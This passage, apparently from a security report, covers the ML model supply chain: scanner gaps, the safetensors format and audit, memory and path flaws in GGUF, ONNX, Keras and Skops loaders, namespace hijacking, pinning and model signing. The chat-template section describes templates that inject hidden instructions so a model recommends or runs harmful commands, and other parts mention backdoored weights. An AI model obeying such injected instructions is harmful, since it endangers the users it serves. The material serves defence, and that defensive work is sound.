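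A failed scan should block loading by default. The nullifAI files and seven of the nine scanner errors in *The Art of Hide and Seek* allowed evasion because a scanner's error didn't count as a warning. Blocking will stop some harmless models, so an organisation needs someone who can review blocked models, or a second scanner that can read the format. For pickle files, the organisation should also keep PyTorch's restricted loader on even after a clean scan, since the loader blocked all 57 models that PickleScan and ModelScan mostly missed.

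## Do safer file formats solve the problem?

Scanners and restricted loaders are meant to make pickle files less dangerous. A format that stores only numbers is safer, because the file contains nothing a loader could call. This largely solves the problem for the weights file, provided the program that reads it handles memory correctly. But a model also needs code to apply the weights, and the format doesn't secure that code.

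Formats that store instructions for rebuilding the model, as well as its weights, are more convenient but much harder to secure. Digregorio and colleagues found that storing those instructions as JSON doesn't solve the security problem.

### A safetensors file, byte by byte

A safetensors file has three parts, which Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* specifies: eight bytes that give the length of the header, the header itself in JSON, and the raw numbers. Suppose a file holds a single 2×2 tensor called `w`, with 1 and 2 in its first row and 3 and 4 in its second. Its header could be

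`{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}`

This is 57 characters long, so the whole file takes up 81 bytes. The table shows them in hexadecimal, apart from the header.

| Position | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `39 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | The header is 57 bytes long (lowest byte first) |
| 8–64 | The JSON text above | Name, number type, shape and location of the tensor |
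| 65–80 | `00 00 80 3F` `00 00 00 40` `00 00 40 40` `00 00 80 40` | 1, 2, 3 and 4, row by row |

The type `F32` means that each number takes four bytes. The two offsets count from the start of the raw numbers, and the second one marks the first byte after the tensor. For a tensor with dimensions d₁ to dₖ and s bytes per number, the reader checks that

end − beginning = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ × s.

Here that is 16 − 0 = 2 × 2 × 4.

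The reader also enforces rules about the file as a whole. The header can't exceed 100 MB, which stops an attacker from overloading the reader with huge JSON. Two tensors can't share a name. An optional entry for notes may contain only text. The tensors must fill the rest of the file with no gaps, overlaps or leftover bytes. The reader doesn't check the numbers in the tensors, so they can include infinities or any weights an attacker chooses.

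### What the safetensors audit found

In March 2023, Trail of Bits spent two person-weeks reviewing the safetensors library for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) lists ten problems, none rated high severity.

One flaw was that the safetensors library checked that the tensors followed one another but not that they reached the end of the file, so anyone could append a second file. ZIP readers ignore data in front of an archive, and a `.keras` model is a ZIP archive. One program could therefore load the file as a harmless safetensors model while another loaded it as a Keras model with a backdoor. To demonstrate this, the team published its report as a PDF that is also a ZIP archive containing four such files. Hugging Face fixed the problem by rejecting files with extra data at the end.

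The size check above also had a flaw. A 64-bit integer can't hold a number as large as 2⁶⁴, so it wraps around to zero, and 2³² × 2³² comes out as 0. A file could therefore declare a tensor of impossible size and still pass if the product wrapped around to a small enough number. The library now stops when a multiplication overflows.

The team also found that programs handled repeated names in the header differently. Hugging Face's own reader rejected them, Python's JSON reader kept the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language used the first, so two programs could load different weights from the same file. Hugging Face resolved this by documenting the rule against repeated names, but other developers can ignore it. The specification still includes a warning that some readers may accept repeated names.

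Other readers have also repeated mistakes that Hugging Face had already fixed. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* describes a C++ reader that doesn't check its multiplications for overflow and accepts a 128-byte file that the official reader rejects. The audit therefore only covers programs that use the official library.

By late April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems. It left the tenth because PyTorch legitimately produces the empty tensors that the auditors wanted the library to reject. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the audit had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is true of the code that reads safetensors files, but the auditors found that a script for converting old files could run an attacker's code.

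### Adoption and control of the format

Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face's hub. On April 8, 2026, the company transferred the project's trademark, repository and governance to the PyTorch Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the project's two core maintainers still lead the daily work and the format hasn't changed.

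The company is also working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch could save models in the safetensors format. This would probably improve security more than the change of ownership, because people who save a checkpoint with PyTorch's own function still create a pickle file.

### What other formats can make a loader do

GGUF is the usual format for running language models on a personal computer. The main program that reads it is llama.cpp, which *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026) describes as the engine behind Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller programs. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, represents a model as a graph of standard operations. The `.keras` and Skops formats are ZIP archives in which a JSON file describes the Python objects that make up the model.

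| Format | Contents besides the weights | What a file can make the loader do | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Names, shapes and text notes | Copy numbers into memory | The format has no way to name code |
| GGUF | Settings, vocabulary and a chat template | Copy numbers, and run the template on each conversation | The template engine has no access to Python |
| ONNX | A graph of operations and the names of other files | Open those files and run the operations | A limited set of operations, which external libraries can extend |
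| `.keras` | A description of the layers, sometimes with Python code | Import classes and functions and call them | `safe_mode` and a list of permitted modules |
| Skops | A description of Python objects | Import classes and functions and call them | The user approves unfamiliar types |

ONNX is a reasonable compromise for someone who only wants to run a finished model. According to Digregorio and colleagues, scikit-learn's documentation calls it the "most secure solution" for saving models, but many scikit-learn models can't be converted to it, and it is poorly suited to further training.

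### Chat templates

A chat template is a small program that combines the separate messages of a conversation into the single text a language model receives. GGUF files store the template alongside the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) explains that C++ programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine, so older attacks that used a template to reach the operating system don't work there.

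A template can still add hidden instructions to the conversation. The model might then recommend a harmful command or, if it can use tools, run one itself. Researchers had demonstrated this by July 2025, and attackers used it in GGUF models on Hugging Face in November 2026. A scanner that looks for dangerous function calls would probably find nothing, because templates normally add text to conversations.

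Switching to safetensors doesn't remove this risk, because models in that format come with the same kind of template in a separate file. But templates are readable text, so a user can compare the template in a converted or fine-tuned model with the original developer's.

GGUF readers also ignore any bytes after the last tensor, while the safetensors library has rejected files with such bytes since the audit. The extra bytes do nothing by themselves, but an attacker can store a malicious program there until something else extracts it.

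### Memory errors in the readers

A GGUF file records the size of each tensor, and the program loading it uses that figure to reserve memory. If the figure is wrong and the program doesn't detect the error, it may read or write outside the reserved area. Most programs that read GGUF files are written in languages that don't prevent this automatically.

Several recent flaws in llama.cpp involved the same kind of overflow as the one in the safetensors audit. MITRE's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a function that could report a size of 4 MB for a tensor that would need exabytes. Build b7824 fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an earlier overflow in the GGUF parser, and the fix missed some places in the same source file. According to Intruder, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, an attacker could still write at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved memory until build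 b8146.

In May 2026, oss-security's *Security Advisory* (2026) listed several flaws in llama.cpp's C++ parser and the Python reference reader for GGUF, including a missing upper limit on the value used to align data in the file. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55093* (2026) reports an unchecked multiplication in a reader for a tensor format other than GGUF. That reader is written in Rust, which many developers choose because it prevents most memory errors.

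A flaw in Ollama shows that a malicious file can do serious harm without running any code. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) describes how an attacker could send a server a GGUF file that falsely listed a tensor as extending past the end of the file. While processing the file, the server would read on into its own memory and save what it found in the model it was creating. The attacker could then make the server upload this model to a registry they controlled. The stolen memory might include passwords for other services or parts of other users' conversations.

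Neither request required a login. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but many operators open it to the network. Version 0.17.1 fixed the flaw by checking that each tensor ends within the file, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). A safetensors reader needs much the same check.

Tokarev and Itach reported ten flaws in llama.cpp in August 2026, five of which were still unpatched when they checked on June 1. They couldn't complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, so they published their own patches for those five. Not all ten flaws could be exploited through a malicious model file. The two most severe arose when the server unloaded an idle model while still handling a request, and another depended on how Android apps shared memory between tasks.

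### References to other files in ONNX

An ONNX model can keep its weights in separate files and refer to them by name. The loader has to check that these names don't lead outside the model's folder. Before version 1.21.0, this check could fail when the folder contained a symbolic link, a small file that redirects to another location. OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026) and *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) describe two such flaws, which let a model read files elsewhere on the computer.

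The loader checked for symbolic links in one place, but OSV's *GHSA-cmw6-hcpp-c6jp* (2026) reports that it did not check for hard links. A hard link is a second name for an existing file and looks exactly like an ordinary file. Version 1.21.0 fixed this too.

Saving a model could also be dangerous. ONNX checked whether the weights file already existed and then opened it for writing, even if it was a symbolic link. According to Enginsight's *CVE-2026-49114*, an attacker with access to the folder could use this to add data to any file the victim could change, such as the list of keys allowed to log in to their account. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-49114* (2026) classifies this as a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, among other things, but the attack didn't depend on timing because the attacker could put the link there in advance.

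Corgea's *onnx Vulnerable to Path Traversal via Symlink* reproduces a suggested fix for the first flaw, which involves opening the file without following links and then confirming that the opened object is a regular file. This is Bishop and Dilger's remedy of checking the descriptor instead of the path. It prevents the file from being swapped between the check and the read, but it would apparently still accept a hard link, because a hard link is a regular file.

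### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano compared 13 ways of saving models from five popular frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost). They considered seven of them security-oriented. Three of these store only numbers. The other four can restore a whole model: Keras with `safe_mode` on, Skops, ONNX and XGBoost's own JSON format. A safe format is easier to make for XGBoost than for most frameworks because XGBoost builds only one family of models, so its files don't need to name any code.

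Only Keras and Skops explicitly advertised secure loading of complete model objects, so the team read their source code and looked for ways to bypass the protection. The table lists all six flaws they found.

| Flaw | Why it worked | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550, Keras | The JSON file could name an ordinary Python function as a layer | Keras 3.9 allows only certain modules, mostly its own |
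| CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906, Keras | A layer could call Keras's internal functions, including one that turned `safe_mode` off | Keras accepts only objects of a suitable type and blocks several internal functions |
| CVE-2025-9905, Keras | Keras ignored `safe_mode` for old HDF5 files | Keras 3.11.3 applies the option to them |
| CVE-2025-54413, Skops | The user approved a class, but an unchecked field chose what to take from it | Skops 0.12.0 checks the class and shows the user the full name |
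| CVE-2025-54412, Skops | The check read two fields and the loader used only one | Skops 0.12.0 requires the expected value in the other field |
| CVE-2025-54886, Skops | When documenting a model, Skops opened any file that wasn't a ZIP archive with Joblib, which uses pickle | Skops 0.13.0 requires explicit permission |

The second Keras flaw shows the limits of approved lists. After the first report, Keras restricted files to trusted modules, and the researchers then built an attack from functions inside those modules. PickleBall had left open whether an attacker could do harm using only permitted functions, and this attack did so in Keras.

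The team reported the HDF5 flaw to Google's security team, which closed the report as infeasible to fix and wrote that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". This meant Google no longer considered the option strong enough to protect users from a malicious file. Google added that the Keras developers might disagree, and the developers did accept the report and release a fix.

Both decisions make sense. The fix closed an easy route that users had good reason to think was already closed. But people have now found three ways around `safe_mode`, so an organisation shouldn't rely on it alone to protect against models from strangers. Fixes also take time to reach users. After Keras 3.9 came out, some Keras 2 releases from 2023 still had far more downloads than most releases of Keras 3.

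The researchers conclude that no file format can guarantee secure loading. The six flaws they found support this for formats that rebuild Python objects. The researchers didn't test whether numbers-only formats are equally weak, because they left safetensors and GGUF for future work.

### How scanners and users judged these formats

Digregorio and colleagues also compared five model hubs and found documented scanning only on Hugging Face. PyTorch Hub was the least protected because it runs Python code straight from GitHub repositories without scanning it.

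With Hugging Face's permission, the team uploaded its six attack files several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three of them "unsafe" and two "safe". The sixth never got a label because one scanner didn't finish, even after a second upload. Both "safe" files were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. Hugging Face had introduced Skops and promoted it as a secure way to save models.

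Even the correct results exposed weaknesses in the scanning. The hub caught the HDF5 attack because one scanner flagged its Lambda layer, a Keras layer that can hold custom Python code. The same scanner also flagged two models with harmless Lambda layers. PickleScan missed an ordinary malicious pickle because its name ended in `.skops`, although another scanner caught it. The test of 11 files was too small to give a reliable error rate, but it shows that "safe" could mean that no scanner was able to interpret the file.

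The team then surveyed people about model loading without telling them the study was about security. Of the 62 who answered, 53 had loaded or shared models. They rated their comfort with short loading scripts from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort.

| Setting | Average comfort | Worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
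| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

People had some reason to feel more comfortable, because both options block simple attacks. But Keras's option reassured people more than PyTorch's, even though it is meant to secure a whole model, which is much harder. The word "safe" may have contributed. The PyTorch question also mentioned that users would have to get the model's code separately, which is a good reason to worry. Of the 44 people outside cybersecurity, only four were concerned about code execution with `safe_mode` on.

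The researchers recruited people through social media and personal contacts, so the exact percentages may not apply more widely, but the Keras result is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 3 × 10⁻⁹). Hubs had a similar effect, with 39 of the 53 saying they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners.

### Does a safe format make a model safe?

The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026) credits safetensors with preventing "arbitrary code execution risks". This is fair when a program is reading the weights, but too broad for a whole repository, where other files also affect what happens.

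A model still needs code to run, which may come from a library such as Transformers or, if the design is new, from the same repository as the weights. An attacker who can persuade someone to run that code does not need to hide anything in the weights.

The configuration file can be dangerous even when the repository contains no code. In CVE-2026-4372, one line in that file made Transformers download and run a package from elsewhere. Storing the weights as safetensors would not have protected against this, or against the Diffusers flaws that let remote code bypass the trust check.

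The format also doesn't show who produced the numbers. If an attacker replaced the 1 in the example file with a 2, the header would still be correct and the file would pass every check. An organisation that requires safetensors and refuses remote code blocks the two easiest ways for a model to run code, but it still needs another way to check that the weights are the ones it meant to use.

### Converting old files

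Converting a pickle checkpoint to safetensors copies its tensors into a file that can't call functions when loaded. Everyone who loads the new copy avoids running any malicious code in the pickle. But the converter has to open the pickle first, so that code may run on the machine doing the conversion.

The 2023 audit found this problem in the conversion script that came with safetensors. The script called `torch.load` without PyTorch's restriction, and its documentation described the converted file as safe without mentioning the risk of the conversion itself. Dahlgren and colleagues explained that an attacker might upload a malicious model that would run code on the hub when the script converted it. They didn't know whether Hugging Face used the script on its own servers, so they gave no severity rating. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation message, which help someone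 who runs the script by hand but not an automated service, where nobody reads the warning.

In 2024, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed that attackers could compromise Hugging Face's online conversion service. The service sent converted weights to repositories as pull requests, proposed changes that an owner can accept. Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks* quotes HiddenLayer as reporting that an attacker could send malicious pull requests from the service to any repository on the hub and hijack any model submitted for conversion.

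A shared converter is an attractive target because it opens strangers' files and people trust its output. When the hub's own service sends a model's owner a pull request offering a safer version of the model, the owner has little reason to suspect that the weights have changed.

Anyone converting files should keep PyTorch's restricted loader on. If it rejects a file, they should convert that file on an isolated machine with no passwords or access tokens. Isolation protects the machine but not necessarily the weights. A pickle that alters the model as it loads, as in the Sleepy Pickle attack, could leave the altered weights in the new file with no trace of the instructions that changed them. The new file's hash also differs from the original's, so the publisher's hash of the original can't confirm that the conversion was faithful.

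## What do pinned versions, hashes and signatures prove?

A safer format limits what a weights file can do, but it doesn't show whether the file is the one the publisher released. Anyone who loads a model by name relies on the hub to match that name to the right files. In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker could take over some model names without breaking into anyone's account. Pinned commits, hashes and signatures make it harder to substitute a different model, but none of them proves that a model is harmless.

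### Taking over a deleted author's name

Hugging Face identifies a model by its author's account name and the model's own name, as in `author/model`. When an author deleted an account, anyone could register the old account name. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) explained how an attacker could exploit this by registering the name, creating a repository with the old model name and uploading a malicious model. Any program that still loads the model by name then gets the attacker's version.

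If an author deletes their account, programs that use the author's model stop working until an attacker recreates it, so some users will notice and switch to another model. A transferred model is more dangerous because users see no interruption and have no reason to check. When an author moves a model to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, and programs keep working. The author may later delete the old account, for instance after another company buys theirs. An attacker can then register the old name and recreate the model there, which overrides the redirect.

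Saraf and Balassiano, of Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested the attack on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI has a catalogue from which customers can deploy Hugging Face models. They found models there that Google had marked as verified, but whose authors had deleted their accounts. They registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server. When Vertex AI deployed it, they gained access to the container that ran the model, an isolated environment with limited reach into the rest of Google's cloud. Google's verification meant only that a model could run on Vertex AI, and evidently didn't tie the catalogue entry to particular files.

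The same attack worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it gave the researchers the permissions of the service running the model. They removed the malicious code from both repositories afterwards. They also found that Kaggle's model catalogue and thousands of open-source projects on GitHub referred to names an attacker could claim, sometimes only in a default setting or an example. They report no real attacks, and the number of projects doesn't show how many people would have loaded a malicious model.

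Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose authors' accounts no longer exist and blocks their deployment. This makes the attack much harder, but someone who re-registers a name between two scans might escape notice, because the account would exist again by the next scan. Saraf and Balassiano describe no similar change by Microsoft. They wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed, and there appears to be no public announcement that Hugging Face has since stopped releasing old names, so it is safer for defenders to assume that it still releases them.

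Hugging Face could adopt a rule that GitHub already has. According to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*, GitHub permanently retires the combination of an owner's name and a repository's name if people copied the repository more than 100 times in the week before the owner changed names, or if they used it heavily in GitHub's automation service. Someone else can then take the owner's old name, but can't use it to recreate the popular repository. A similar rule would protect the models most worth attacking, but not a model that was popular years ago and is now used only by a few old programs.

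### What pinning fixes and what it costs

Pinning a commit stops the attack because a commit's hash depends on its files and history. The attacker's new repository contains different commits, so a request for the old hash fails. If the attacker uploads a copy of the original history, the request succeeds but returns the original files. Pinning also prevents the Diffusers race (CVE-2026-45804).

Users should pin the full hash, which normally has 40 characters on Hugging Face. A library may treat a shorter string as the name of a branch or tag, which a new owner could create. Saraf and Balassiano's example has only 16 characters.

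The most serious drawback of pinning is that users also stop receiving fixes. If the publisher repairs a flaw in the model's Python code or removes a malicious file, everyone who pinned the earlier commit keeps the bad version until they change the pin. Someone therefore has to follow the model's updates and review each new commit, as they would for any other software the organisation depends on.

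A pinned commit can also disappear. If the author deletes the repository, a machine without a cached copy can't load the model. That is safer than loading an attacker's replacement, but it could stop a service from starting. Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning and verifying the model, then keeping a copy in storage that the organisation controls. The organisation then no longer depends on the hub, but it has to protect the copy.

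A pin also covers only one repository. Remote code may need its own pin through `code_revision`, and the configuration file can name other repositories, as it could in the vLLM flaws. Files in those repositories can still change after the first repository is pinned. Before relying on a pin, an organisation should list every repository that the loading code contacts and pin each one, or load the model with network access switched off.

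A user who pins a commit still trusts the hub to return the files that belong to it. An attacker who controls the hub's servers could send different files, and the user would notice only if a program on their own machine recomputed the hashes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that an intruder had entered part of the company's production systems and gained access to internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered public models.

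### From a single hash to a public log

Each of the following methods adds something to the one before it.

| Method | What a successful check proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of one file | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed | Who produced the hash, and which other files belong with it |
| Manifest | Every listed file matches, and no file is missing | Who wrote the manifest |
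| Signed manifest | Someone using a particular key or identity approved this set of files | Whether a thief used the identity, and whether a newer version exists |
| Entry in a public log | The signature is in a record that anyone can inspect | Whether anyone is checking the record |

A hash is useful as proof because nobody should be able to find two inputs that produce the same hash. Git usually identifies commits with an older hash function, SHA-1. In 2017, researchers created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker who can do this could show one version to a reviewer and deliver the other. Git now detects the known technique, but a manifest that uses the stronger SHA-256 gives better protection.

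A model needs a manifest because it consists of several files that affect one another. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends one signed manifest for the whole model. If the publisher signed each file separately, users would have to collect and check many signatures, and the files could become mismatched.

The program that checks a manifest should also reject files the manifest doesn't list. If an attacker added `None.py` to a model folder, as in the Diffusers flaw, every hash in the original manifest would still match. CoSAI suggests hubs could reject such additions, but users need the same protection for their local copies.

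CoSAI also points out that users can save time by checking only the files they need. If a repository contains both safetensors and pickle weights, a user might check only the safetensors file. This is safe only if the library then loads that file and nothing else. If it opens the pickle instead, the user has loaded an unchecked file.

A signature ties the manifest to the holder of a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits this exact manifest. CoSAI compares a signature to a claim by a named person, so users have to decide whether they trust that person before they check the signature. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken a deleted author's name could sign a malicious model under their own identity and pass the check.

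A public log helps when someone steals a key or misuses an identity. If a thief has to record each signature in the log, the real publisher can discover a release they didn't sign, provided that someone watches for new entries under the publisher's name. This discovery comes after the release, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the protection when it describes a log that prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

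### Valid signatures on old or harmful models

A signature stays valid after a better version comes out. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, describes three attacks that exploit this. Suppose a publisher has signed three versions of a model, and the first contains Python code with a security flaw.

- In a rollback attack, someone who controls a mirror gives users version 1 after version 2 has come out.
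- In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps offering version 2, so users never learn that version 3 exists.
- In a mix-and-match attack, the mirror combines files from different versions, such as the newest weights with the oldest code.

A signed manifest prevents the third attack within a single model, because each manifest lists the files of one version. It doesn't help when a user combines separately signed parts, such as a base model and an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour).

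The Update Framework counters rollback with version numbers inside the signed data. The user's program records the highest number it has seen and rejects anything lower. The signed data also expires, which counters freezing because a mirror that withholds updates eventually has nothing valid to offer. One signed file lists the current versions of the others, and another signed file with a short expiry identifies the newest list. This prevents a mirror from mixing versions. A first-time user has no earlier number to compare, so expiry dates are their main protection against an old version. Expiry dates work only if the computer's clock is right.

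These protections are designed for users who want the latest version. A user who pins a commit stays on one version, so a rollback can't happen unless someone changes the pin. The user still needs a trustworthy way to learn of security flaws in that version.

A signature does not prove that a model is harmless. A signed pickle can run code as easily as an unsigned one, and a publisher can sign weights that contain a hidden trigger, knowingly or not. CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It suggests combining signatures with rules such as a ban on pickle files.

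Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature before every use. This detects changes made after signing, but a model trained on secure computers can still have learned from poisoned data. Google's claim that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model" if the training systems are trustworthy is therefore too strong.

The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds shows how much this limit matters. The attackers inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own key, so better protection for the key wouldn't have helped. CoSAI incorrectly mentions the attack as an example of attackers using leaked keys to sign malicious files.

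### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that is stored alongside the model and covers the weights, configuration files and any other files in the set. Because the signature is separate, it works with every file format and doesn't alter the model.

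Publishers can sign with a long-lived key, but the project recommends Sigstore, a service that avoids the need to store one. Signing with Sigstore works like this:

1. The signing tool computes a hash for each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists SHA-256 and BLAKE2 as the available hash functions and says that the tool can hash a large file in parts.
2. The tool writes the file names and hashes into a manifest.
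3. The signer logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token that confirms who they are. An automated training job can use an identity of its own.
4. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links this identity to a new public key. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
5. The tool signs the manifest with the matching private key.
6. The tool records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public log and receives proof of the entry.
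7. The tool saves the manifest, signature, certificate and proof together in the signature file.

To check the model, the user gives the verification tool the model files, the signature file, the identity they expect and the name of the identity provider. The tool confirms that the certificate belongs to that identity and that the log contains the signature. It then checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The model passes only if everything matches.

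The signature file can come from the same hub as the model, because verification fails if an attacker changes it. The signer's expected identity has to come from somewhere else, such as the publisher's own website. If the user copies that identity from the model's page, an attacker who controls the page can supply both a signature and a matching identity.

The certificate's short life limits how long a thief could use a stolen private key, but the model's signature doesn't expire with it. Sigstore designed the log entry so that users can verify the model long after the certificate expires. The log can show when somebody signed a model, but not whether a newer version exists. The OMS format that Maruseac and colleagues describe contains a list of files, optional notes and a signature, none of which identifies the latest version. A publisher who wants to prevent rollback or freeze attacks therefore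 needs an additional system.

Publishers who don't want the public service can sign with a company certificate, a certificate they issue themselves, a plain key or a private copy of Sigstore. These options are easier to fit into an existing system, and they keep the names of unreleased models out of a public record. But someone who misuses a private key may leave no public trace.

### Who signs models and who checks them

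NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, this made NGC the first major hub to do so. The company signs each model just before publication, so the signature doesn't reveal changes made between training and signing. CoSAI recommends also signing at the end of training, because an insider could alter the model in between.

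Signed models, including NVIDIA's copy of Meta's language model Llama 3.1, have a badge in the catalogue. The signature on that copy proves that NVIDIA released it, but not that its files match Meta's. To check a signature, the user has to install a tool, download the model and the signature separately, fetch NVIDIA's certificate and run a command.

Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the certificate from an address belonging to the NGC catalogue. An attacker who took over the catalogue's servers might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check would still succeed. A user who had saved the certificate earlier, or confirmed it through another source, would notice the change.

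It is less clear how far Google's Kaggle has adopted OMS. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes OMS as integrated into Kaggle but later calls the work a prototype and an experiment. In this design, authors upload models as usual, and the hub automatically signs them under the uploader's account, then checks the signature and displays the result.

Automatic signing would probably cover far more models than a separate signing command, but its signatures would be only as trustworthy as the hub's account system. A thief with a stolen password could upload a model and get a valid signature in the victim's name. If a hub releases old account names, an attacker who registers a deleted author's name might also take over the identity that users expect to see. The hub could prevent this by putting a permanent account number in the certificate or by never reusing names.

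In June 2026, Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* announced that automated build systems could upload models by proving their identity for each job instead of storing a long-lived access token. This leaves attackers with fewer tokens to steal. It controls who can upload a model but doesn't give users a signature to check. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have announced signatures for models.

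No widely used loader appears to check signatures by default. Sigstore says its software makes it possible to build the checks into hubs and libraries such as PyTorch, but does not say those projects have done so. For now, a signature mostly protects people who know it exists and run the command to verify it themselves. This is a weak defence, since most users would never notice a missing signature.

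A signature, like a hash, stops matching when someone converts a model or makes a smaller version for a laptop. CoSAI proposes a chain of signatures, in which whoever makes the new version signs a statement about the model it came from. The chain shows who is responsible for each step, but users still have to either trust that the person did the conversion honestly or repeat it themselves.

### Checking a 100 GB model

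Checking a hash means reading the whole file, which takes time for a large model. An ordinary hash function also has to process the data in order, because each step depends on the previous result.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, removes this restriction. Suppose a file has four pieces, A, B, C and D. The computer hashes each piece, then hashes the results for A and B together and the results for C and D together. It then combines these two hashes into one, the root, which represents the whole file. The hashes of the four pieces don't depend on each other, so the computer can calculate them at the same time. Someone who trusts the root can check piece C alone if they also have the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B.

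A 100 GB model divided into pieces of 4 MB has 25,000 pieces. Each level of the tree has half as many hashes as the one below, so the number of levels above the pieces is

⌈log₂ 25,000⌉ = 15,

where the brackets mean rounding up. To check one piece, a user needs the piece itself, the trusted root and 15 other hashes, one from each level. At 32 bytes per hash, that is 480 bytes. If a publisher changes one piece, they have to hash that piece again and update the 15 hashes above it, instead of processing all 100 GB.

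The tree saves little for someone who downloads a whole model, because a plain list of all 25,000 hashes takes up only 800 kB and also lets the user check pieces separately and in parallel. The tree is more useful when a program has to verify individual pieces with short proofs, or when a publisher makes frequent small changes. With either method, checking the complete model requires reading all 100 GB.

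Even without a hash tree, the delay from hashing a model is often acceptable. *Sentry* reports that a processor took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which was about 8.6 GB. At that speed, hashing 100 GB would take about five minutes. Downloading that much at one gigabit per second takes more than 13 minutes, and a program can compute the hash as the data arrives. The delay matters more to a company that starts many servers a day from its own fast storage and wants to check the model each time.

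### Moving the check to the GPU

*Sentry* reduces the delay by hashing the model on the GPU after it has loaded there. In the main tests, its fastest hash-tree method was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. The largest speedup was for SHA-3, a hash function that the CPU computed slowly. For SHA-256, which many CPUs have special instructions for, the speedup on the same GPU was at most 30 times. The method needed only 54 MB of extra GPU memory for GPT2-XL.

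These comparisons give the GPU an unfair advantage, because it used a tree of hashes while the processor computed an ordinary hash one step at a time. The processor had 64 cores and could also have worked on many parts of a tree at once, so some of the gain comes from the tree and not the GPU. The paper doesn't separate the two effects.

*Sentry* also can't stop a malicious pickle from running its code, because it checks the weights in GPU memory, after that code has run. The method suits safetensors much better, because it can still detect altered weights before anyone uses the model. Publishers would have to provide a signature made for this method, since its result doesn't match an ordinary hash of the file.

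*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by Intel researchers, similarly proposes checking a model on the GPU, partly for speed and partly to close the gap between checking it on the CPU and running it on the GPU. Hashing the copy already in GPU memory would detect changes made during the transfer. Changes made after the hash would still go unnoticed unless the memory was protected or the check was repeated.

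The paper says the time to hash a 100 GB model falls from minutes to seconds, but it gives no timings for particular hardware. Its other figures are hard to reconcile. It estimates that a processor would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB, but elsewhere it gives several minutes for one 100 GB model. It also claims a time of less than a millisecond per gigabyte. The connection it describes carries 32 GB per second, so moving one gigabyte to the GPU would take about 31 milliseconds before hashing began. The claimed speed could be achieved only for data already in GPU memory.

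For models that don't fit in that memory, the researchers propose loading one piece at a time, hashing it and then removing it to make room for the next. The program would have to load each piece again to use it, and an attacker could change the piece in between, which is the gap between check and use that the proposal was meant to close.

The sample code for PyTorch has the same problem. It reads the file to compute a hash and then gives PyTorch the file's path, so PyTorch opens the file a second time. An attacker who can write to the folder could replace the file between the two reads. The code also marks the model as verified without comparing the hash with an expected value, unless the user supplies keys for checking signatures. The paper presents only the main parts of the program, so the full version may be safer, but the sample isn't safe to copy as it stands.

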